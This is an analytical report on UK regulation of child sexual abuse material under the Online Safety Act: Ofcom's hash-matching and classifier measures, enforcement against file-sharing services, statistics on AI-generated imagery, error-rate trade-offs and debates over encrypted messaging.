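# Ofcom's hash-matching rules and AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

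## How hash matching works and which services Ofcom expects to use it

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos of child sexual abuse that are illegal to make, hold or share. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes companies responsible for keeping CSAM off their online services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. Ofcom's main recommendation for finding CSAM is hash matching. A service computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each image its users upload and compares it with a database of hashes of images that specialists have already confirmed as illegal.

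The argument for automated detection is that CSAM is so prevalent on many services that human moderators alone cannot find and remove it fast enough, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025). But hash matching only finds copies. An image that no specialist has seen has no hash in any database, and people can now make such images in quantity with generative AI models. Ofcom and Parliament both took steps in 2026 to address that gap, though hash matching is the older and better tested part of the regime.

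### What the Act requires and what a code recommends

Section 10 of the Act sets out these duties. They apply to "user-to-user" services, where people can come across what other users have posted or stored, such as social networks, forums, video sites and file-sharing sites. Providers must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering CSAM and other "priority" illegal content, and to manage the risk of offenders using the service to commit related offences. They must also run systems that minimise how long such content stays online, and remove it quickly once they know about it. These duties took effect on 17 March 2025. Under section 9, providers had until 16 March 2025 to assess the risk of illegal content appearing on their services.

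Section 10 does not mention hashes. Ofcom supplies this detail in codes of practice, which are lists of recommended measures. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft of 25 June 2026 that includes some amendments not yet in force, describes the measures' legal status in its opening pages. A provider that implements the measures recommended for its kind of service counts as complying with the corresponding duty. If those measures include safeguards for free expression and privacy, the provider also counts as complying with the Act's separate duties on both.

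A provider may instead meet the duty through what the Act calls alternative measures. It must then keep a record of what it did and why it thinks this satisfies the Act, and have particular regard to users' free expression and privacy. A service therefore doesn't break the law merely by not using hash matching, but it does if what it does instead falls short of section 10.

Government publicity tends to blur the difference between a requirement and a recommendation. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) said that pornography sites "must" find and remove CSAM with hash matching. *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the online safety minister's statement to Parliament on the same day, accurately said that Ofcom "recommends" it.

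Still, the two words may differ little in practice. Ofcom can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut the service off. A provider that follows the code can point to that in its defence, while one that departs from it has to show with its own evidence that it met its duties. No provider in the file-sharing cases described below satisfied Ofcom with a different method.

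### From a confirmed image to a removed upload

Hash matching starts when an analyst at a specialist organisation examines a suspected image and decides whether it is illegal. In Britain the best known of these organisations is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that takes reports from the public and supplies lists of hashes to technology companies. If the analyst confirms that the image is illegal, software computes its hash and adds it to the list. Companies receive the hashes but not the images. When somebody uploads a file, the service runs the same software on it, compares the result with the list, and blocks or removes the file if there is a match.

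What counts as a match depends on the kind of hash. Changing one pixel of an image gives it a completely different cryptographic hash. Two cryptographic hashes match only if they are identical, which in practice means the files are identical too. False matches almost never happen, but a copy no longer matches if somebody has resized it or an app has automatically compressed it.

A perceptual hash function computes a hash from how a picture looks. A very simple one might shrink the picture to an 8-by-8 grid and record a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one, giving a 64-bit hash. Compressing the picture hardly changes the pattern of light and dark, so the hash hardly changes. The software can count the bits that differ between two hashes and declare a match if the count is low enough. Ofcom recommends perceptual over cryptographic matching because perceptual matching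 is likely to detect more CSAM.

This tolerance means that unrelated pictures occasionally match, and these false matches can add up quickly. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that hashes are 64 bits long and that two of them match if they differ in 10 bits or fewer. A compressed copy of a listed image differs from the original in 4 bits, so the system catches it. Now take two unrelated images and treat their hashes as random strings. There are 2⁶⁴ possible hashes, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. About 1.8 × 10¹¹ of them lie within 10 bits of any given hash, since that is the number of ways to flip up to 10 bits out of 64. The chance that the two unrelated images match is therefore about one in 100 million.

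The service compares each upload with every hash on the list, so the risk of a false match grows with the list. If the chance of a false match is one in 100 million per comparison and the list holds a million hashes, about 1% of lawful pictures will be flagged. A service that receives ten million uploads in a day would flag about 100,000 lawful pictures. If those uploads included 100 real copies of listed images and the system found every one, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

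Precision and recall are the standard measures of this trade-off. Precision is the share of flagged items that are illegal, and recall is the share of illegal items that the system flags. In the example, recall is perfect and precision is about 0.1%. Tightening the threshold from 10 bits to 4 cuts the expected false matches for the day to less than one, but the system then misses any copy that differs from its original by 5 or more bits. Longer hashes are a better remedy, because with 256 bits and the same proportional tolerance (40 bits), the chance of two random hashes matching drops below one in 10²⁸.

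Real systems therefore use longer hashes than the toy example, and their operators choose thresholds carefully. Even then, the calculation underestimates the rate of false matches because it treats hashes as random. Two lawful pictures with similar layouts tend to have similar hashes, so operators have to measure the true error rate on real uploads.

### What Ofcom's measure asks of a service

The hash-matching measure for CSAM, ICU C9, sets no minimum hash length, matching threshold, or target for precision or recall. Providers should strike "an appropriate balance" between precision and recall, taking into account how much CSAM their service is likely to attract, what share of their matches are false and how good they are at catching those errors. They should also weigh the importance of not sending false reports to the National Crime Agency, the police body that handles serious and organised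 crime. They should review the balance at least every six months and record how they struck it.

Leaving the settings open is sensible in one respect, since a setting that suits a small image host could produce too many false flags on a large social network. But two services can then both follow ICU C9 and catch quite different shares of the same material. An outsider would have trouble telling which one catches more, because under the measure providers are expected to keep records of their settings and error rates but not to publish them.

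Ofcom has stricter requirements for the list of hashes. It must include some from an organisation with expertise in identifying CSAM, and that organisation needs arrangements for checking images before adding them, updating the list, removing mistakes and keeping the database secure. The hashes together should reflect the range of material that is illegal in any part of the United Kingdom, so a foreign list based on a narrower legal definition would not be enough by itself. A service can add hashes of material its own moderators find, if it has its own checks on them.

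These conditions matter because a wrong entry causes the same error on every service that uses the list. Some databases of intimate images shared without consent contain hashes that nobody had verified when they were uploaded. Under ICU C14, the parallel measure for these images, a provider should treat the first match to an unverified hash only as a reason to suspect the file, and review it. ICU C9 has no such step because analysts have already checked the hashes.

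Under ICU C9, moderators should review "an appropriate proportion" of the matches, starting with those most likely to be wrong. A service that reviewed none of its matches would not be following the measure, although the government's press release, which described platforms removing matched content "without anyone having to see it first", is fair about many individual removals. Users can also complain if a service takes down something lawful. Errors will have more serious consequences under the November 2026 changes, in which Ofcom also recommends banning users who share child sexual exploitation and abuse content.

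When a service first installs the technology, it should scan everything already on the service within a reasonable time. It should then check new uploads before other users can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards. All of this applies "where technically feasible".

### Which services the measure covers

Whether ICU C9 applies to a service depends on the service's purpose, its number of monthly users in the United Kingdom, and its level of risk for image-based CSAM.

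| Kind of user-to-user service | Monthly active UK users | Risk of image-based CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| File storage and file sharing | Any number | High |
| Any other kind | More than 700,000 | High |
| Any kind | More than 7 million | Medium or high |

The first row covers services whose main purpose is to let people store files and share them through links. Ofcom sets no minimum size for these services because the evidence suggests that offenders are particularly likely to use them to share CSAM. Other small services, such as a forum with half a million British users, fall outside ICU C9 even if their risk is high, although section 10 still applies to them. The provider's location makes no difference.

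The measure also applies only to content that users communicate publicly. Ofcom has separate guidance on how to distinguish public from private communication, and ICU C9 does not cover private content, whether or not the service encrypts it. The measure does not extend to machine-learning tools that estimate whether a new image is illegal. The code's definition of perceptual hash matching expressly excludes technology that compares images through machine learning.

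On 16 November 2026 Ofcom widened the range of services that should use hash matching to detect CSAM. In the decision, published as an update to its *Statement* (2025), it made clear that user-to-user pornography services, where users upload the material, should use hash matching. The section 10 duties do not cover pornography that a provider publishes itself.

The summary of the decision gives no minimum number of users for pornography sites. The exact terms are in the draft amendments to the code, one of the documents in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). In Ofcom's June draft, the measure on intimate images already covered high-risk pornography services of any size. The CSAM measure in that draft had no such category, so it covered a pornography site only if the site met one of the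 tests in the table.

The extension is not yet in force. As Murray explained to Parliament, either House has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the amended codes, which take effect 21 days later, so they cannot be in force before January 2027.

The IWF welcomed the change. Its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, called hash matching "tried and trusted" in the government's press release, and IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* describes the new rules as shaped by the charity's evidence. The IWF knows this field as well as anyone, but it also supplies the hashes and argued for the rules, so its approval is not independent evidence that they will work.

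### The file-sharing programme

The best evidence of what ICU C9 does in practice comes from file sharing. On 17 March 2025, the day the section 10 duties took effect, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme for file-sharing and file-storage services. Law enforcement, the IWF and the IWF's counterparts in Canada and the United States helped it identify the services most likely to host CSAM. On 1 April Ofcom sent some of them formal notices, giving them a month to provide their risk assessments and describe how they found and removed known CSAM.

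Ofcom offered two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, what it calls compliance remediation, a short period in which a provider can fix a problem and avoid a formal investigation. By October 2025 both had taken steps to implement perceptual hash matching, and Ofcom took no further action against them. Pixeldrain, another file-sharing service, had adopted the technology by April 2026.

The most recent case to close concerns Transfer.it, a service run by the file-storage company Mega. Ofcom doubted that Mega had rated the risk properly and that it was matching both images and videos against hashes from an expert source. Mega revised its risk assessment and confirmed that it had fully implemented perceptual hash matching for both. Ofcom's *Mega's compliance assurances in respect of Transfer.it* (2026) records that the case opened on 9 April 2026 and closed on 17 August. Ofcom says it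 will keep monitoring whether the measures work.

On 10 June 2025 Ofcom opened formal investigations into seven file-sharing services, six of which have since become unavailable in the UK. It has closed those six cases, though it may reopen the last two. In *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025), Ofcom counts such withdrawals as a success that "significantly reduced the likelihood" of people in the UK seeing illegal content on those sites.

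That claim is reasonable for those sites but much weaker for CSAM in general. Four of the six providers took steps to make their services unavailable to British users, but blocking one country doesn't remove the files, which people elsewhere can still open. There is also direct evidence that traffic moved. Pixeldrain came to Ofcom's attention because two of the services under investigation were redirecting their users to it. Ofcom got Pixeldrain to introduce hash matching, which is a better result than withdrawal alone, but it may not always be able to follow users to a new service.

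Ofcom's updates on the programme also do not report how many images the newly installed systems have matched or removed, or whether the amount of CSAM in circulation has changed. They do show that enforcement got four file-sharing services to adopt hash matching. I expect this to make known images harder to share on those services, but I am inferring that from how the technology works, and nobody has published a measurement.

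The seventh service under investigation, Im.ge, neither cooperated nor left. On 17 December 2025, Ofcom fined its provider £20,000 for ignoring two formal requests for information, including one for its risk assessment. Ofcom added a penalty of £100 a day until the provider responds, for up to 60 days, which could bring the total to £26,000. It has not yet decided whether Im.ge did enough about CSAM.

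In February 2026 Ofcom provisionally found that the provider of Im.ge had not carried out a proper risk assessment. The provider responded with one dated 3 March, nearly a year after the deadline. Ofcom withdrew its provisional finding and issued a revised one on 29 July, on the grounds that the new assessment was late and inadequate. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge and its compliance with duties* (2025), last updated on 30 July 2026, lists the case as open, with no final decision on the risk assessment or the section 10 duties.

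A file-sharing service with 7 million or fewer monthly UK users comes within ICU C9 only if it is at high risk of image-based CSAM, and its provider assesses that risk itself. Pixeldrain and Mega both had to raise their own risk ratings as part of settling with Ofcom. If a provider refuses to do so, section 134 of the Act allows Ofcom to determine the outcome of the assessment in certain circumstances. Ofcom proposes to use that power on Im.ge and treat it as a high-risk service, whatever its provider's own assessment concludes.

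## AI-generated images that no database contains

A hash list cannot cover a newly generated image, because no analyst has seen it yet. A service that checks the image against the list finds no match, whatever threshold it has chosen, and the upload goes through. After someone reports the image and an analyst adds its hash to the list, services can block later copies. They will find the first upload only if they also check stored files against the updated list.

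Hash matching also misses new photographs, but this matters less when offenders mostly share old material. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American charity, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected CSAM from companies and the public. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies sent it in 2025 were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. These figures probably overstate repetition online, because many companies find CSAM by hash matching, which only finds repeats. Still, a single assessment by an analyst can stop many later uploads.

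Generative AI weakens that advantage by making new images easy to produce. Suppose there are 10,000 illegal uploads. If they are ten images uploaded 1,000 times each, analysts need to assess only ten images, and hash matching could then stop nearly all the other uploads. If they are 10,000 different images uploaded once each, analysts have to assess all 10,000, and the resulting hashes stop none of the uploads.

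Offenders post AI-generated CSAM in forums and sell it, so at least some of it circulates as copies and is worth adding to hash databases. But the IWF's figures on AI count the images and videos it finds and don't record how often each one reappears, so they cannot show how much of this material hash matching would catch.

### UK law and the IWF's lists

An AI-generated image may show a child who does not exist. It may also be an ordinary photograph of a real child that somebody has altered to make it sexual, or a new image of a past victim that an offender has made from the original abuse pictures. All three kinds are illegal in the UK if they are indecent and look like photographs.

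The main law, section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978, predates AI image generation. It covers an indecent "photograph or pseudo-photograph" of a child, and a pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Under section 7, a pseudo-photograph counts as showing a child if it gives the impression that the person shown is a child, so prosecutors don't need to prove that the child exists. Cartoons, drawings and other images that don't look like photographs come under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child.

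The IWF's lists follow the same division, regardless of whether the child is real. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that analysts add realistic AI images to the Hash List alongside photographs and put non-photographic ones on a separate list. In 2025 they assessed 4,586 AI images as realistic CSAM and only 81 as prohibited images.

Whether an older hash might help depends on how the image was made. A wholly synthetic image has no earlier entry in the database, and neither does an altered school photograph, because the original was lawful. If the image shows a past victim, the database may well contain the pictures that the offender started from. A perceptual hash could still match if the changes are slight, but it won't match a new scene, even though an analyst may recognise the child at once.

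Children can sometimes get an altered photograph onto the list themselves. Report Remove, a service of the IWF and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The figure includes other kinds of editing as well as AI. By the end of June, the IWF had confirmed 268 reports of suspected fakes as CSAM and acted on them, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

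Laws on AI-generated CSAM vary outside the UK, and the European Union has no uniform ban. In February 2025, police forces from 19 countries pursued a group that distributed wholly AI-generated material. Europol said that gaps in national law had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. A hash list from a country where wholly synthetic images are lawful might leave them out, so Ofcom's condition that a service's hashes reflect UK law has some use.

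### How the IWF counts

The IWF has monitored AI-generated CSAM since early 2023. At first, analysts could often recognise it by its glossy, airbrushed look. In 2024 they surveyed one dark-web forum and found that 90% of the AI images they assessed were realistic enough to fall under the same law as photographs. In 2025 analysts found that the polished look was no longer a reliable sign, because many AI images were now grainy or badly lit, like amateur photographs.

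According to *Harm without limits* (2026), the IWF's main report on the subject, the charity's analysts now record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this. The source might be a forum where the creator discusses making the image. Sometimes analysts can also tell that an image is synthetic because they know the victim and know that the event never happened. Without such clues, they count a convincing AI image as a photograph. The IWF therefore thinks its count may be too low, and any undercount is likely to grow as the generators improve.

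The count also measures files, not children or incidents, and creators sometimes make large sets showing the same child. But the IWF counts a grid of several pictures as one image, and 180 of the 4,586 AI images in 2025 were grids. A "report" is a different unit, since one report can lead to a page with many files.

| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports of all kinds | 291,730 | 311,610 | – |
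| Reports containing AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | – |
| Realistic AI images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Realistic AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | – |

The 2025 total for confirmed reports comes from the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026), and the 2024 total comes from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The 2024 figures for AI images are derived from the 14% rise in images and videos combined that the IWF announced in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). A 14% rise to 8,029 in 2025 implies about 7,000 in 2024, and only 13 of those were videos.

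The whole increase in 2025 therefore came from video, while the number of still images fell by about a third. The published figures don't show why. Offenders may have switched to video, analysts may have spent more of their time on it, or more of the still images may have been mistaken for photographs.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF had found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. (The comparison uses a 2025 total of 4,512, slightly below the one in the annual data.) But 2025 was a low year for still images, and 6,310 is below the implied total for 2024. Because the 2026 figure covers only six months, 2026 will probably have the highest total of the three years by a wide margin. The half-year figures do not cover video, which is where the growth was in 2025.

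### Why the percentages are so large

The IWF has widely publicised the rise from 13 videos to 3,443 as an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is correct, but the absolute number is more informative because the percentage depends heavily on the small 2024 count. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024 instead of 13, the same 2025 total would have been an increase of about 13,000%.

The 2024 figure was low because the technology was poor. The first wholly synthetic videos that the IWF documented that year flickered and moved jerkily, and analysts could easily tell them from real footage. Better video models came out in 2025, and offenders adopted them at once. A count of realistic videos will jump when the technology first makes them possible, and it can't keep growing at the same rate.

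A few discoveries can also change the total a lot. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the IWF found 1,286 AI videos on 210 webpages in the first half of 2025, an average of about six per page. The IWF's analysts search for CSAM as well as acting on reports, so their findings depend partly on where they look. The IWF warns against treating its data as a measure of how common CSAM is worldwide.

The same caution applies to severity. UK sentencing guidelines sort CSAM into three categories, of which Category A is the most severe. In 2025, 65% of the AI videos were in Category A, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos. The IWF concludes that offenders are using AI to make more extreme material than before. That is plausible, since a generator removes practical limits on what an offender can depict, but the two groups of videos may also come from different kinds of site. The proportion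 of AI videos in Category A also changed during the year. It was 78% in the first half, which implies about 57% in the second if the IWF did not revise the earlier figures.

Still images show a more mixed pattern. 23% of AI images were in Category A, compared with 15% of other images, which fits the IWF's conclusion. But 64% of AI images were in Category C, the least severe, compared with 50% of other images.

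### Why a small share of reports can matter

AI-generated CSAM is a small part of what the IWF deals with. In 2025 it appeared in about one in 630 confirmed reports and made up 1% of the criminal images and about 5% of the criminal videos.

Many of the children in AI-generated CSAM are real, which is one reason to take it seriously. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025, many of them victimised by someone with direct access to them. New images can also prolong the harm that existing ones cause past victims. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been photographed or filmed said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had happened. The survey predates generative AI, but a realistic new image of a survivor gives them the same reason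 for fear.

The other part concerns police time. An image that no database contains may show a child who is being abused now and whom police could still rescue, so investigators have to establish whether the child exists. If they wrongly decide that a photograph is synthetic, they may leave a child in danger, and the opposite mistake means they spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist. *Harm without limits* makes this argument but doesn't measure how many hours police lose, so the size of the burden is uncertain.

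Companies rarely label AI-generated files as such when they report them to NCMEC, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Companies had marked just over 11,000 files that way.

### The 400,000 reports in Childlight's index

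In November 2026, Childlight, a child-safety research institute, published a much larger number. Its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) shows AI-related reports rising from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), Childlight itself warned that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

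NCMEC's numbers cover any report to the CyberTipline with some connection to generative AI. NCMEC divides the 2025 total as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in AI training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
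| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 200,000+ |

The total therefore includes images that companies found in training data, though these are only about 3% of it. A bigger problem is that NCMEC can't tell what role AI played in half of the reports. About 182,000 other reports concern people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM, which is strong evidence of demand. But a failed attempt may produce no new image. In most of these cases the user also gave the AI service an existing file, which the service could have caught by hash matching if it was already in a database.

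The CyberTipline's AI figures are not comparable with the IWF's 491 reports, in which an analyst had confirmed illegal AI-generated material. The CyberTipline also receives reports from companies with users all over the world, and its AI figures rise when more of those companies start reporting.

NCMEC's own annual report gives an even higher total, 1.5 million AI-related reports. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had scanned material from the public web before using it to train AI models. Subtracting those leaves roughly the 400,000 in Childlight's index. Amazon's reports were not about generated images. According to Amazon's explanation, cited in an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, all 380,000 of its reports from the first half of 2025 were hash matches to known CSAM.

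After human review, Amazon found that 99.6% of its 1,098,047 reports of suspected CSAM in training data that year were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest. Because Amazon had scanned billions of items, it had wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand, even though only about one flag in 250 was correct.

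## Ofcom's 2026 code on detecting images not seen before

To find an image that no database contains, a service needs software that analyses the image itself. This is usually a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM. On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament a new Ofcom code under which some services should use technology that can detect CSAM not already in a database.

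### From the 2025 proposal to the 2026 code

Ofcom proposed the idea in June 2025 as two draft measures. Under ICU C11, a provider would find out whether "proactive technology" existed for detecting certain kinds of illegal content. The Act uses this term for automated tools that look for illegal content before anyone reports it, including both hash matching and classifiers. The provider should deploy the technology if it was feasible on the service and met Ofcom's criteria for accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias. Under ICU C12, a provider would review its existing tools and bring them into line with the same criteria where feasible.

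A provider could therefore look for a tool and end up deploying none. Ofcom's draft guidance accepted that if a provider could not bring down a high rate of false positives, it might conclude that the technology could not meet the criteria.

Ofcom had also proposed that services consider tools for detecting grooming, fraud and content encouraging suicide, but the final version covers only image-based CSAM. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom dropped automatic fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in the tools for CSAM images. Ofcom plans to consult on other harms in spring 2027.

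The code applies only to some services. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), which announced the decisions, addresses the measure to "certain service providers", and Martin describes them as large technology platforms. File-sharing services had good reason to expect to be included. *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025), a briefing by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group on what the draft meant for such services, listed both measures as content scanning duties. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published the measure as a new code, separate from the one that contains ICU C9, so the user-number thresholds for hash matching do not automatically carry over.

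Like ICU C9, the measure covers only content that users share publicly. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 1-3* (2026) explains that this is because Schedule 4 of the Act bars Ofcom from using a code to recommend proactive technology that analyses private content or its metadata.

If Parliament does not object, the rules should take effect in February 2027. Martin reports that they will not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service. A provider will not be exempt just because complying is expensive or requires it to redesign its service.

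### What a classifier does differently

Developers train a classifier on images that people have labelled as illegal or lawful. The model learns patterns that distinguish the two groups and gives each new image a score, for instance between 0 and 1. The service chooses a threshold and treats any image that scores above it as suspect.

Unlike hash matching, a classifier may flag a picture that no analyst has ever assessed. Under the June 2025 draft, a provider was therefore to treat a flag only as a reason to suspect the content, and then review it under its normal moderation rules.

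Some of the classifier's mistakes occur because the legal question is difficult. A picture doesn't always show whether somebody is 17 or 19, and an innocent family photograph may share features with an illegal one. A better model will make fewer of these errors, but people also disagree about some of these cases.

A classifier doesn't need to distinguish AI-generated images from photographs, since realistic child sexual abuse imagery is illegal in the UK either way. If a generator imitates photographs well, a classifier trained on photographs should have a fair chance of recognising its output, but this needs to be tested. In its announcement, Ofcom gives no precision, recall or false-positive rate for the tools it trusts, on photographs or on AI-generated images. Test results could also become outdated as the look of AI-generated CSAM changes.

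### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if illegal images are rare. If users upload 100 million images to a service and 1,000 of them are illegal, a classifier with 90% recall will flag 900 of the illegal images. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it will also wrongly flag about 100,000 lawful images, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged images will be illegal.

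| False-positive rate | Illegal images flagged | Lawful images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

All these numbers are assumptions, and the table makes the improvement look easier than it is. As with hash matching, a stricter threshold usually lowers recall, so a service would need a much better classifier to go from the first row to the last while keeping recall at 90%.

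A classifier's precision also depends on how many of a service's uploads are illegal. If the classifier from the first row were used on a site where 100,000 of the 100 million uploads were illegal, it would flag 90,000 illegal images and still about 100,000 lawful ones, so 47% of its flags would be correct. That is the same precision as in the last row of the table, even though this classifier is a hundred times more prone to false positives than the one in that row. Classifiers are therefore easier to justify on services where offenders are known to share CSAM than on a site for family photographs.

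Human moderators can catch false positives, but at 30 seconds per image, they would need about 840 hours to check the roughly 101,000 flags in the first row. A second classifier could do some of this checking. If it kept flagging 1% of the false positives and 90% of the true ones, 810 illegal images and about 1,000 lawful ones would remain. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If their developers trained them on similar images, both may well be wrong about the same pictures.

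The harm to users will depend on how many errors remain after the review. Under the November decisions, services should permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM. Martin reports exceptions for victims, and possibly for people who promptly report images they did not want to receive, since somebody could send CSAM to harass another user. Neither exception would help a user whose lawful picture the classifier and the moderator both mistook for CSAM.

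### Is the measure too vague to be lawful?

Ofcom did not say how many errors of this kind would be too many. Graham Smith, a technology lawyer at Bird & Bird, argued in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures* (August 2025) that this omission could make the proposal incompatible with human rights law. The Society for Computers and Law reprinted the full argument as *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025).

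It starts from the European Convention on Human Rights. Blocking lawful posts interferes with freedom of expression, and a state can only interfere through rules clear enough for people to foresee their effects with reasonable certainty. Lawyers call this the "prescribed by law" test. A measure has to pass it before a court asks whether the interference is proportionate. Smith accepts that general principles can be clear enough, provided that people can predict how they will apply.

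The test usually limits what public officials may do. But under the Online Safety Act, companies decide whether to remove a post. Smith therefore argues that the rules must make the companies' decisions predictable too.

In Smith's view, the draft code did not do that. Like ICU C9, it called for an "appropriate balance" between precision and recall, and for human review of an "appropriate proportion" of flags, listing factors to consider but giving no numbers. Providers could apparently send anything that people did not review to a second automated system, and would set their own accuracy target for its decisions.

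Two similar services could therefore follow the code and remove very different amounts of lawful material. Ofcom acknowledged in its consultation that the impact on free expression could vary significantly between services. Smith concludes from this that users cannot foresee what will happen to their posts, so the measure may fail the "prescribed by law" test. Smith also concludes that a court could not judge whether the measure was proportionate, because nobody had said how much interference with lawful speech was acceptable.

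Ofcom defended its flexibility in the same consultation. It said the right balance depends on the type of harm, the level of risk and the service. It also pointed out that, under the measure, providers would moderate everything a tool flagged but would not have to remove all of it. Ofcom considered the interference with free expression proportionate, given the severity of the harms and the safeguards in the code.

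The base-rate example partly supports Ofcom. A single maximum false-positive rate would make little sense if the same rate gives 47% precision on one service and 0.9% on another. But Ofcom could, for example, have capped the share of removals that turn out to be wrong. Each service could then adapt its settings to its own risk, and a court would still have a number to apply.

Ofcom has partly met the objection about foreseeability by confining the final code to CSAM images. Smith pointed out that automated tools analyse the post but not the surrounding facts, which can determine guilt or innocence. This is a serious problem with fraud, because an honest investment advert and a dishonest one may have identical wording. With CSAM, illegality depends mostly on the image itself, so users can generally tell what the law forbids, even if they can't predict when a classifier will make a mistake.

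The proportionality objection is harder to meet by narrowing the code. Neither Ofcom's announcement nor Murray's statement to Parliament mentions a maximum error rate or a minimum share of human review. If the new code, like ICU C9, sets neither, a court could examine a particular provider's error rates but would have no Ofcom benchmark to compare them with.

### Private messages and scanning on devices

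Many of the arguments about detection concern private messages, which the code does not cover. Some messaging services use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message. The company that carries the message therefore cannot check it with a hash match or a classifier on its own servers.

Client-side scanning gets round this by checking the image on the user's phone or computer before the app encrypts it. Supporters say this is the only way to find CSAM sent over end-to-end encrypted services. Some services have other clues, such as user reports and group names, but these don't let a company check the images systematically.

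Security researchers and privacy campaigners reply that scanning on the device defeats the purpose of encryption. The message still travels encrypted, but if the scanner reports a match, someone outside the conversation learns about the message's contents. Whoever controls the hash list or the classifier also decides what the scanner looks for. A government could later demand that it look for something else, and users would find this hard to check.

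False positives are another concern. People send enormous numbers of lawful pictures in private, and if illegal ones are rarer there than on public file-sharing sites, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. Moderators checking those flags would see private family photographs. Scanning only for known images should reduce errors, but it would miss newly generated images. The case for using device scanning against AI-generated CSAM therefore depends largely on classifiers, which are more error-prone than matching known images.

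Apple announced a client-side scanning system in 2021 but shelved it in 2022 after heavy criticism. In November 2026 Ofcom told campaigners who wanted such scanning that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices".

Ofcom did revise its guidance on encrypted groups. According to Martin, a service may judge a whole group without decrypting any messages, using its profile picture, its description, or coded terms that a British police report supports. In DCMS's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), the IWF's Hannah Swirsky welcomed the idea that services should act on the information they have in encrypted environments.

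The guidance will help most with groups that advertise their purpose, and it can do little about those with an innocuous name and picture. It also puts at risk people who joined a group without understanding its purpose, because the service judges the group as a whole. Ofcom acknowledged that this kind of enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

### Technology notices

Ofcom has a stronger power that can reach private messages. Under section 121 of the Act, it can issue a technology notice requiring an individual provider to use accredited technology to find CSAM in public or private content, if it considers this necessary and proportionate. A notice can also cover terrorism content, but only content shared publicly. Unlike a code, a notice is an order, and the provider must make any changes to its service needed to use the technology.

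This could still lead to client-side scanning, which Ofcom has not ruled out. Ofcom has no power over devices, which suggests that it could not order a phone manufacturer to build a scanner into every handset, but a messaging company's app is part of the company's service even when it runs on a user's phone. Ofcom has said it will consider whether a requirement is technically feasible before issuing a notice, although the Act does not oblige it to.

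Ofcom can require a particular tool only if Ofcom or a body it appoints has accredited the tool as meeting the government's minimum standards of accuracy. The government published these standards as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September 2026, and they came into force the same month.

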